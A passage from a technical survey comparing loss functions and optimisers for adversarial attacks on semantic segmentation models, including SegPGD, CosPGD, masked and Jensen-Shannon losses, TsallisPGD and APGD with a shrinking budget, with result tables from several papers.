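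Two implementations of the paper's formula could produce attacks of different strength, depending on whether they treat the cosine as a constant. The formula places the cosine inside the gradient, which taken literally means differentiating the weight as well. In the simplified case, the product of weight and cross-entropy peaks at p of about 0.4 and falls to zero as p does, so gradient ascent would raise p for a badly misclassified pixel back towards 0.4.

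Agnihotri and colleagues tested DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on Pascal VOC with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. After 100 iterations, DeepLabV3 had a class-wise mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. CosPGD's gradient changed direction from one iteration to the next less often than those of the other two attacks, while the size of SegPGD's gradient changed more and more as the run went on. In one of their examples, after 40 iterations, PGD and SegPGD had relabelled most of the image with a class that was present in it, so the region where that class belonged was still labelled correctly. Only CosPGD changed the labels in that region too.

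With very few iterations, the choice of attack could change which model appeared more robust. Under SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations, but less robust from five iterations on. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 appeared more robust from the start. CosPGD also applies to tasks without right and wrong labels, such as estimating motion between two video frames, where SegPGD's split between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels has no direct meaning.

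These differences are small compared with the differences between papers. Gu and colleagues had attacked an ordinary DeepLabV3 on the same dataset, with the same budget, step size and number of iterations. Their plain PGD attack reduced its mIoU to 2.85%, about what Agnihotri and colleagues obtained with SegPGD.

### Independent comparisons of SegPGD and CosPGD

Croce and colleagues compared SegPGD and CosPGD in 18 combinations of model and budget, with 300 iterations each. SegPGD lowered pixel accuracy more than CosPGD in all 18, which contradicts the ranking in the CosPGD paper. They had no published code for either attack, so they implemented both from the papers, with advice from the CosPGD researchers. They ran both with ordinary PGD and chose the step sizes by a small search at two budgets.

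When Matyasko and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, they gave every loss the same stronger optimiser, again with 300 iterations. CosPGD now came out ahead. Over 21 settings and six attacks, its average rank for pixel accuracy was 2.81, against 4.05 for SegPGD and 5.95 for plain cross-entropy. Both groups attacked the same adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, and its pixel accuracy shows how much the optimiser may have contributed:

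| Attack | Ordinary PGD, 12/255 (Croce and colleagues) | Stronger optimiser, 12/255 (Matyasko and colleagues) | Stronger optimiser, 4/255 (Matyasko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | – | 53.1% | 89.0% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% | 88.7% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% | 88.8% |

At 12/255, CosPGD with ordinary PGD was weaker than plain cross-entropy with the better optimiser. The optimiser is the obvious explanation for CosPGD's 22-point gain, but the two groups may also have implemented the cosine weight differently, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The ranking of SegPGD and CosPGD depends on the implementation, but plain cross-entropy was the weakest attack in the one comparison that used the same optimiser throughout.

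The results at 4/255 fit the gradient argument. No attack in the table lowers the model's clean accuracy of 92.7% by more than four points. The few wrong pixels are therefore unlikely to dominate the sum, and reweighting gains almost nothing. At 12/255 about half the pixels are wrong, and reweighting lowers accuracy by a further 17 or 18 points.

### PAdam-Cos uses one cosine for the whole image

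Halmosi and colleagues use cosine similarity without any cross-entropy. Their attack PAdam-Cos, which replaces the plain gradient steps of PGD with the Adam optimiser, minimises a single number for the whole image:

$$\cos(e_y, u) = \frac{\sum_a u_{a,y_a}}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\sum_a \sum_k u_{ak}^2}}.$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot map of true labels, with the same shape as the full array u of logits. CosPGD computes a cosine for each pixel from probabilities and uses it as a weight, while PAdam-Cos computes the cosine from raw logits and uses it as the loss. The numerator is the sum of the true-class logits, so each has the same direct influence whether or not its pixel is classified correctly. Confident pixels keep the gradient they would lose under cross-entropy. However, the attack can lower the cosine without changing any predicted labels, for example by lowering all K logits of a pixel by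 the same amount.

Halmosi and colleagues ran PAdam-Cos for 200 iterations at 8/255 and compared it with a version that used plain cross-entropy and the same optimiser. On an ordinary DeepLabV3 for Cityscapes, PAdam-Cos reduced image-wise mIoU to 0.00%, and cross-entropy reduced it to 1.39%. But cross-entropy could be the stronger attack on adversarially trained models. On a DeepLabV3 that they had trained entirely on images perturbed by SegPGD, it reduced mIoU to 23.11%, against 25.40% for PAdam-Cos. This was the lowest result of the ten attacks they tried on that model, several of which used losses designed for segmentation. The model still classified more than two thirds of the pixels correctly under all ten attacks together, which again left fewer wrong pixels to distort the gradient.

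### EroSeg starts with uncertain pixels

SegPGD treats all correct pixels alike. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, argue that an attack should begin with the uncertain ones, often found near object boundaries or in complex textures, and go on from there to the confident ones. Their attack EroSeg includes a pixel in the loss only if its label is still correct and the model's confidence is below a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 0.8 and rises with the iteration t:

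$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - \tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8, \quad \beta = 0.8.$$

This gives 0.91 after one iteration, 0.96 after two and more than 0.996 after five. The gradual spread therefore ends within a few steps, after which EroSeg attacks nearly all the correctly classified pixels. Song and colleagues describe it as a spread from sensitive pixels to their stable neighbours, but the formula depends only on confidence, not position. EroSeg also weights object pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3.

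Song and colleagues motivate the threshold with an experiment in which attacking only the correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. They infer that such pixels are stable. Another possible explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes as confidence approaches 1, so the attack makes little progress even if the pixel is vulnerable. Matyasko and colleagues choose the opposite order, with a Tsallis loss that emphasises confident pixels first and shifts towards uncertain ones later. Neither group tested the other's attack.

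Song and colleagues compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and their boundaries. They ran all five on DeepLabV3 and PSPNet for Pascal VOC at 8/255, for 3 to 50 iterations. EroSeg gave the lowest mIoU throughout, falling below 5% by iteration 7 and below 3% at iteration 10. Elsewhere in the paper, ten iterations of PGD leave the ordinary versions of the two models at 8.60% and 8.11%. The result is evidence mainly that EroSeg needs fewer iterations, because other attacks had already brought ordinary models to zero at this budget. Some of its advantage may also come from the metric, since 20 of the 21 classes in the mIoU are object classes and extra weight on object pixels helps to lower it.

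EroSeg is mainly meant to supply images for adversarial training. Song and colleagues trained one DeepLabV3 with three steps of EroSeg and another with three steps of PGD. Under 20 iterations of plain PGD on Pascal VOC, the first kept an mIoU of 21.62% and the second 21.05%. However, in experiments by Gu and colleagues, plain PGD was still far from its final result after 20 iterations.

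## Bounded and masked losses

SegPGD and CosPGD weight the cross-entropy loss to reduce its bias towards misclassified pixels. An attack can instead use a loss that levels off on those pixels, or leave them out of the sum. Croce, Singh and Hein tried both in *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) and kept both in a later revision with a new title. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues added a family of losses with an adjustable parameter that determines which pixels matter most.

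### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. Let P be the K probabilities that the model gives at a pixel, $e_y$ the one-hot vector of the true class, and M their average. Then

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P \,\|\, e_y) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + e_y),$$

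where $D_{\text{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_k A_k \ln (A_k / B_k)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Comparing $e_y$ directly with P would give −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. But M gives the true class a probability of at least one half, so the logarithm stays finite. Writing out the sums leaves a function of p alone:

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p \ln p - (1+p)\ln(1+p)\,\big].$$

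The loss is 0 at p = 1 and approaches ln 2, about 0.69, as p goes to 0. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a misclassified pixel adds only 0.03 to the loss, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel adds 0.24, compared with 0.8 under cross-entropy.

The derivative of this loss with respect to p is ½ ln(p/(1 + p)), which still goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0. The attack needs the derivative with respect to the logits, however, and softmax contributes a further factor, $\partial p / \partial u_k = p\,(\mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k)$. The product is

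$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{JS}}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p \ln\!\Big(\frac{1+p}{p}\Big)\,\big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big).$$

The factor p shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the gradient vanishes as p goes to 0. The last bracket is the gradient of cross-entropy, so the JS loss amounts to cross-entropy with a weight of ½ p ln((1 + p)/p). This weight is 0.023 at p = 0.01 and 0.34 at p = 0.9. If a single rival class has all the remaining probability, the full gradient is largest at p of about 0.32. Pixels that are wrong but could easily become correct again therefore have the most influence on an attack with this loss.

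Croce and colleagues also tried their new losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, because a model in training has to learn from exactly the pixels to which the JS loss gives less weight.

### Masked cross-entropy

Masked cross-entropy is simpler. It leaves out every pixel that is already wrong:

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot (-\ln p).$$

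DAG used the same rule in 2017 without a fixed budget. Another 2017 attack, by Metzen and colleagues, ignored pixels that the model already assigned to the attacker's target class with enough confidence. Croce and colleagues say that no one had explored the masked loss for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

The mask makes the loss discontinuous. At the moment a pixel's prediction flips, its true class is tied with another class, so p is at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.69). Once the prediction has flipped, the mask sets the pixel's loss to 0. The total loss therefore drops by at least 0.69 each time the attack succeeds at a pixel, even though the attack is supposed to maximise it. These drops would distort APGD's choice of step size, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

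A second difficulty, which Gu and colleagues saw in DAG, is that a misclassified pixel has no influence on the next step, so that step may restore its correct label. The pixel then re-enters the loss, and Croce and colleagues warn that the attack could start to oscillate.

One way to reduce the risk is to stop pushing a pixel only when it is well past the decision boundary. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) describes an attack on models that segment whatever object a sentence refers to. Those built on the Segment Anything Model output a positive number for each object pixel and a negative one for the rest. To erase the object, the attack minimises the squared distance between these numbers and −10, and a pixel's gradient stops only when its number falls below −10. The attack therefore keeps pushing down a pixel at −1, even though it is already outside the predicted object.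 The paper justifies the cut-off by arguing that work on pixels outside the predicted object is wasted. The margin should also make it harder for these pixels to return, though the paper does not argue this.

EroSeg narrows the mask instead, but after its first few iterations it is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on object pixels. Song and colleagues did not compare EroSeg with that loss, so their results do not show how much the confidence threshold contributes.

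The first version of the paper by Croce and colleagues had a second masked loss, the masked spherical loss. It lowers the logit of the true class after dividing all K logits of the pixel by their joint length:

$$L_{\text{MSL}} = -\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot \frac{u_y}{\|u\|_2}.$$

They suggest that the division helps by bringing the logits of different pixels to the same scale. The revised paper replaces this loss with one aimed at mIoU.

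### A masked loss for mIoU

Because class-wise mIoU pools the pixels of the whole test set, Croce and colleagues attack an upper bound on it instead. For any class c, leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only raise the fraction:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c}.$$

$N_c$ is the number of pixels whose true class is c, so the right-hand side is the accuracy on that class. The attacker cannot change $N_c$, because it depends only on the labels. Averaging over the classes gives a bound that is a plain sum over images and pixels:

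$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{TP_c}{N_c} \;=\; \sum_{n} \sum_{a \in \text{image } n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_a = y_a]}{K\, N_{y_a}}.$$

The middle term is the class-balanced accuracy. Each image contributes its own term to the sum on the right, so an attack can lower the bound one image at a time. In the earlier two-bird example, the accuracy is 87.8% on bird pixels and 100% on background, which gives a bound of 93.9%, compared with an actual mIoU of 92.4%.

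The sum still counts correct pixels, so it needs a proxy loss. Masked cross-entropy already concentrates on the correct pixels, and dividing it by the size of the class adds the weights from the bound:

$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\, \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot (-\ln p).$$

This is the balanced masked loss. Croce and colleagues count $N_y$ in the training images, so the attack can be run without the rest of the test set. Bird pixels get a much higher weight than background pixels, as they do in class-wise mIoU. But because the bound ignores false positives, the attack does not directly optimize for them.

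### Different losses win at different budgets

The table gives results for the three losses on two adversarially trained models, the tiny Pascal VOC model and an ADE20K model that uses the Segmenter transformer architecture. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then class-wise mIoU, in per cent, after 300 iterations of APGD. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Model and budget | Masked | Jensen-Shannon | Balanced masked |
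|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 4/255 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 90.4 / 67.4 |
| Pascal VOC, 8/255 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 77.5 / 38.4 |
| Pascal VOC, 12/255 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| ADE20K, 4/255 | 56.9 / 17.8 | 55.6 / 16.6 | 57.6 / 15.6 |
| ADE20K, 8/255 | 36.2 / 8.5 | 34.2 / 7.7 | 37.8 / 5.6 |
| ADE20K, 12/255 | 10.5 / 2.2 | 11.2 / 2.2 | 11.7 / 1.3 |

Croce and colleagues report the same figures for four more robust models. For accuracy, the JS loss is the strongest of the three on all six models at 4/255, and masked cross-entropy is the strongest on all six at 12/255. At 8/255 the result is mixed, and some of the differences are too small to be meaningful, since repeating the attacks on the tiny model with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.4 points.

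The balanced loss is effective at lowering mIoU, as expected from its derivation, but less effective at lowering accuracy. It gives the lowest mIoU on all six models at 8/255, and at 12/255 it gives the lowest on five and ties for lowest on the sixth. At 4/255 it gives the lowest mIoU on the three ADE20K models but the highest of the three losses on the Pascal VOC models. This exception may arise because the loss does not account for false positives. Most pixels in Pascal VOC are background, and turning them into objects lowers the IoU of those objects, but the balanced loss gives background pixels very little weight.

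Croce and colleagues also compared the three losses with SegPGD and CosPGD in 18 combinations of model and budget. The best of their losses gave lower accuracy in 15 combinations and equal accuracy in the other three, and lower mIoU in 17. Masked cross-entropy alone gave the lowest accuracy of the five attacks in 11 combinations, and the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15. The comparison favours the new losses because they ran with APGD and a budget that shrinks during the attack, while SegPGD and CosPGD ran with ordinary PGD.

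On the tiny Pascal VOC model at 12/255, masked cross-entropy left 31.5% of the pixels correct, 13.8 points fewer than SegPGD and 25.1 fewer than CosPGD. When Matyasko and colleagues gave all the attacks the same optimiser, the masked cross-entropy result stayed at 31.5%, but its lead shrank to 4.4 points over SegPGD and 3.1 over CosPGD. In this case the optimiser seems to account for most of the original lead.

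Croce and colleagues conjecture that the best loss changes with the budget because the budget affects how easily misclassified pixels flip back. With a large budget, an attack can push these pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely flip back, so it can safely ignore them and work on the rest. With a small budget, most pixels are either still correct or only just wrong, so the attack also has to keep the flipped pixels misclassified, which the JS loss does, unlike the mask. The researchers did not count how many pixels flip back at each budget, which would test the conjecture directly.

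Results from other groups only partly support the conjecture. Halmosi and colleagues tested the JS loss, masked cross-entropy, the masked spherical loss and SegPGD's loss on six DeepLabV3 models for Cityscapes at 8/255, using Croce and colleagues' optimiser for all four. On the two models that kept some robustness, the JS loss gave the lowest image-wise mIoU of the four. On one of them it reached 17.15%, the lowest of all ten attacks tried, compared with 18.13% for masked cross-entropy. This fits the conjecture, because many pixels were still correct. But the JS loss also gave a lower mIoU than masked cross-entropy on the ordinary model (0.67% compared with 1.51%), where nearly all the pixels were wrong.

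The figures of Matyasko and colleagues contain a clearer exception. On the ADE20K Segmenter at 8/255, the JS loss beat masked cross-entropy, 34.4% to 36.0%, with about half of the originally correct pixels already flipped. Masked cross-entropy won, 63.7% to 66.0%, at 0.25/255 on a Cityscapes PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, a 2021 adversarial training method that mixes clean and perturbed images, although more than two thirds of the originally correct pixels were still classified correctly. The amount of robustness left therefore does not by itself determine which loss is best. The model's confidence in its pixel predictions may also matter.

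### TsallisPGD and its adjustable peak

Matyasko and colleagues replace the choice between separate losses with a parameter q. Their attack, TsallisPGD, maximises the Tsallis cross-entropy

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad q \neq 1.$$

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy −ln p. For q below 1 it never exceeds 1/(1 − q). At q = 0 it is simply 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to all the wrong classes together. Its derivative shows the relation to cross-entropy:

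$$\frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p} = -p^{-q} = p^{\,1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{p}\Big).$$

The factor −1/p is the derivative of cross-entropy, so each pixel gets a weight of $p^{1-q}$ relative to plain cross-entropy. This weight is p at q = 0 and p² at q = −1, so a pixel with p = 0.01 counts for a hundredth or a ten-thousandth as much, respectively.

To find which pixels the loss favours, Matyasko and colleagues start from the lower bound on the squared length of the cross-entropy gradient, which is proportional to (1 − p)². Including the new weight gives

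$$g(p) = p^{\,2(1-q)}(1-p)^2.$$

The first factor suppresses pixels with a low p, and the second suppresses pixels with a high p. Setting the derivative of ln g to zero gives the peak in between:

$$\frac{2(1-q)}{p} = \frac{2}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The peak is at 1/2 for q = 0, 2/3 for q = −1, and 4/5 for q = −3. These are the maxima of the lower bound, which serves as a proxy for the gradient. The bound and the gradient peak at the same point if only one wrong class competes with the true one.

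The next table compares the losses in that simple case. It shows the length of the gradient at a pixel relative to its length at a pixel with p = 0.6 under the same loss. The comparison has to be relative because multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not affect PGD.

| p of the true class | Label | Cross-entropy | Masked | Jensen-Shannon | q = 0 | q = −1 | q = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
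| 0.01 | wrong | 2.48 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 1.75 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| 0.999 | correct | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Masking removes the misclassified pixels but doesn't change the relative influence of the correct ones. Lowering q also shifts influence among the correct pixels towards those the model is confident about, but a pixel at p = 0.999 has little influence even at q = −3. The JS loss is very similar to the Tsallis loss at q = 0.5, whose peak is at 1/3. The two also gave similar results on the tiny Pascal VOC model, where the JS loss left an accuracy of 88.7%, 74.0% and 38.4% at the three budgets, and q = 0.5 left 88.8%, 73.9% and 38.5%.

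### Fixed values of q and the schedule

Matyasko and colleagues first tested six fixed values of q on three adversarially trained models: the Cityscapes DDC-AT PSPNet, the tiny Pascal VOC model and the ADE20K Segmenter. The best value depended on the model and the budget. On Pascal VOC and ADE20K, accuracy was lowest with q = 0.5 at 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. Larger budgets thus favoured more emphasis on confident pixels, much as they had favoured masked cross-entropy over the JS loss. Cityscapes did not follow this pattern, since q = −2 was best at the smallest budget and q = −1 at the other two.

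They therefore let q rise linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. They chose this range from six combinations of start and end values because it had the best average rank on held-out validation images. The peak starts at 0.75, reaches 0.5 after two thirds of the run and ends at 0, where the loss is plain cross-entropy. A pixel at p = 0.01 has more influence than one at p = 0.9 only from about iteration 250 of 300. In SegPGD, which also ends close to cross-entropy, this happens after a fifth of the run.

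The table gives the pixel accuracy, in per cent, after each attack. The last column gives the best result from several runs, each with a different fixed value of q.

| Model and budget | Cross-entropy (q = 1) | Best fixed q | Schedule | Fixed values combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 61.9 |
| Cityscapes, 0.5/255 | 43.0 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Cityscapes, 1/255 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
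| Pascal VOC, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Pascal VOC, 8/255 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Pascal VOC, 12/255 | 52.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| ADE20K, 4/255 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| ADE20K, 8/255 | 39.9 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| ADE20K, 12/255 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The schedule seems to do about as well as the best fixed value, without needing to know that value beforehand. It may not be better, because its figures come from the final comparison, where plain cross-entropy scored up to 1.6 points differently than in the fixed-q experiment. The combined runs are stronger than the schedule in every row but take several times as many iterations.

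### TsallisPGD against the other losses

The final comparison covers seven models at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Two are ordinary PSPNets and two are DDC-AT PSPNets, one of each for Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. The other three are robust models from Croce and colleagues, including the tiny Pascal VOC model and the Segmenter. Every attack ran APGD for 300 iterations with the same shrinking budget and one random start, so only the loss differed. Matyasko and colleagues ranked the six attacks in each setting and averaged the ranks.

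| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD reduced accuracy the most in 16 of the 21 settings and mIoU the most in 13, counting ties. On average, accuracy was 1.8 points lower under TsallisPGD than under the JS loss, and the largest gap was 7.7 points, for the tiny Pascal VOC model at 12/255. The gap between TsallisPGD and masked cross-entropy was only 0.3 points on average and 2.0 at most, and many of the differences are no bigger than the variation between random seeds that Croce and colleagues measured.

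TsallisPGD's lead over masked cross-entropy comes almost entirely from the three models of Croce and colleagues, where it was ahead in eight settings and tied in the ninth. On the four PSPNets it was ahead in three settings, tied in four and behind in five. Its worst result was on the Cityscapes DDC-AT model at 1/255, where it left 4.1% of the pixels correct, against 2.7% for masked cross-entropy, 3.0% for CosPGD and 3.8% for the JS loss. Measured by mIoU, it lost in eight settings to masked cross-entropy, CosPGD or, once, SegPGD, mostly by 0.2 points or less.

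The comparison did not include SEA, the full three-loss ensemble of Croce and colleagues, or the balanced masked loss. Published figures still allow a comparison with SEA on the three models that both papers test, because their results for masked cross-entropy and the JS loss on those models differ by at most 0.7 points of accuracy. Accuracy is lower under SEA in all nine settings, for example 28.1% against 30.7% on the tiny Pascal VOC model at 12/255. SEA uses three runs of 300 iterations, so a single attack could hardly be expected to match it.

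The omission of the balanced loss matters more, because one run takes as much computation as one run of TsallisPGD. In the figures of Croce and colleagues, the balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings, including 6.7% against 9.7% on the tiny model at 12/255. TsallisPGD therefore ranks first on mIoU only among the six attacks in the comparison.

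## Step sizes, iterations and the shrinking budget

The loss determines the direction of each step, but an attack also needs a rule for step size and a number of steps. These choices can matter as much as the loss. Much of the 22 points that CosPGD gained from one paper to another probably came from a stronger optimiser, which combines APGD with a budget that shrinks during the attack.

### How APGD sets its step size

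Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. A large step crosses the permitted range quickly but jumps over good perturbations, while a small one may never get beyond the nearest peak of the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on robust image classifiers. Even with 1,000 iterations per run, the loss tended to level off below the value APGD reached.

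APGD takes the usual signed step and then mixes in part of the previous move:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + 0.75\,\big(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}\big) + 0.25\,\big(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. In the earlier example, the red value of 120 is limited to 112–128 at ε = 8/255. If it is at 112 and its gradient is positive, the signed step moves it to 128. The second formula shortens this move, and the value ends up at 124 if it did not move in the previous iteration.

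APGD decides whether to halve η at a series of checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
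- APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At least 17 of the first 22 steps must therefore raise the loss, or APGD halves the step size η. The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls all the way back in the fourth, it rises in exactly 75% of steps and meets the first condition with no overall increase. After halving η, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and searches around it. With ε = 8/255 and a halving at every checkpoint, η would shrink from 16/255 to a sixteenth of 1/255.

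The tester still chooses the number of iterations, and APGD spreads its search over all of them. A run of 300 iterations keeps its first step size until iteration 66. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends higher. A tester who stops a 300-iteration run after 100 iterations would therefore probably get a weaker attack than one who planned for 100.

They also compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often the best. Most of the classifiers on which APGD lost had gradient masking, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on them. The main benefit for an evaluator is that APGD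 doesn't require a step-size search on each new model, and published comparisons often skip that search.

### PAdam adapts the step for each colour value

APGD uses the same η for every colour value in the image. Halmosi and colleagues offer PAdam as an alternative. For each colour value, its optimiser Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. PAdam uses a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far:

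$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \hat v \leftarrow \max(\hat v, v),$$

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x' + \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\Big).$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages. Halmosi and colleagues use a step size α of 2/255 and 200 iterations, and project back into the budget after every update. If the gradient of a colour value stays constant, m/√v̂ settles near 1 and the value moves by about 2/255 per iteration, as it would under PGD. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the value hardly moves, whereas PGD would move it back and forth by the full step.

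On five of six DeepLabV3 models for Cityscapes, PAdam with plain cross-entropy gave a lower image-wise mIoU than APGD with SegPGD's loss and a shrinking budget. On the DDC-AT model, for instance, mIoU was 1.09% under PAdam with 200 iterations and 2.81% under the other attack with 300. The exception was a model that Halmosi and colleagues had trained only on images perturbed by PGD, where mIoU was 20.66% under PAdam and 17.74% under the other attack. Plain cross-entropy is the weaker loss when both losses are used with the same optimiser, so PAdam's better results on the five models are probably due to Adam. However, the experiment did not test both optimisers with the same loss, and most of those five models have almost no robustness to measure.

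### Masked losses and the stalling test

APGD treats a higher loss as a better attack, but masked cross-entropy stops counting a pixel's loss once the pixel is misclassified. Suppose 1,000 correctly classified pixels each have a true-class probability of 0.55, and hence a loss of about 0.6. If one step flips them all, the masked loss falls by about 600, and APGD counts this successful step as a failure unless the loss on the remaining correct pixels rises enough to compensate. After enough such failures, APGD would halve η and return to the point with the highest masked loss, where the 1,000 pixels may well still be correct.

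Croce and colleagues apply the mask only to the gradient, so the correct pixels alone determine the direction of the step, while APGD measures progress by the ordinary cross-entropy over all pixels. In the example, that loss rises when the 1,000 pixels flip, because the true class of each now has a probability of at most one half. But ordinary cross-entropy can also rise when the true class of an already wrong pixel becomes even less probable, so the point with the highest loss may not have the most wrong pixels. The Jensen-Shannon loss needs no mask, so it can supply both the gradient and the measure of progress.

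### Starting with twice the budget

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues noticed that APGD sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. When they raised ε, accuracy eventually fell to zero. They concluded that the gradients were informative and that gradient masking was not the cause.

Their remedy is to start with a budget that is too large and reduce it in stages, an idea taken from an earlier attack on classifiers under a different norm. The attack first runs at 2ε, then at 1.5ε and finally at ε, with the iterations divided in the ratio 3:3:4. Before each new stage it projects the current perturbation into the smaller budget and continues from there. For ε = 8/255 and 300 iterations, this gives:

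| Iterations | Budget | Permitted range for a red value of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 16/255 | 104–136 |
| 91–180 | 12/255 | 108–132 |
| 181–300 | 8/255 | 112–128 |

If the red value is 135 after the first stage, the projection cuts it to 132. If it is still 132 after the second stage, the next projection cuts it to 128. Neither projection changes a value of 123. The final perturbation is within the original limit, so the score still counts as a result at 8/255.

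An attack is stuck when no small permitted change raises the loss. Many colour values are then already at the edge of the budget and cannot move further along their gradients. A wider budget lets them move, which changes the logits of all the pixels that depend on them and, in turn, the gradients of other colour values. The model may become less certain about pixels it was almost certain about, and their cross-entropy gradients, previously close to zero, then become large enough to use. Projection onto the smaller budget undoes part of the damage but keeps the sign of every change. The next stage therefore starts from a pattern that already works at a larger size and that the attack might never have found within the small budget. The pattern may no longer work after shrinking, which is a reason to spend the largest share of the iterations at the true ε.

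### Longer runs, restarts and random seeds

A tester with 300 gradient computations per image could also use them for one long run at constant ε, or for three runs of 100 iterations from different random starting points, keeping the best result for each image. Croce and colleagues compared these options with the shrinking budget on the tiny Pascal VOC model at 8/255 and 12/255, using the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. The shrinking budget gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, by a large margin at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in every case. The test covers only this model.

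Restarts are a standard tool against classifiers, where a run either changes the one label or fails, and a new starting point offers another chance. Against a segmentation model, each restart must attack hundreds of thousands of pixels from scratch with a third of the iterations. The choice of starting point also seems to matter little. In the supplement to *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Croce et al. repeated their evaluation of the tiny model with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for SEA, their ensemble of the three losses.

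| Budget | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.6 ± 0.1 | 64.9 ± 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 71.7 ± 0.3 | 34.6 ± 0.1 |
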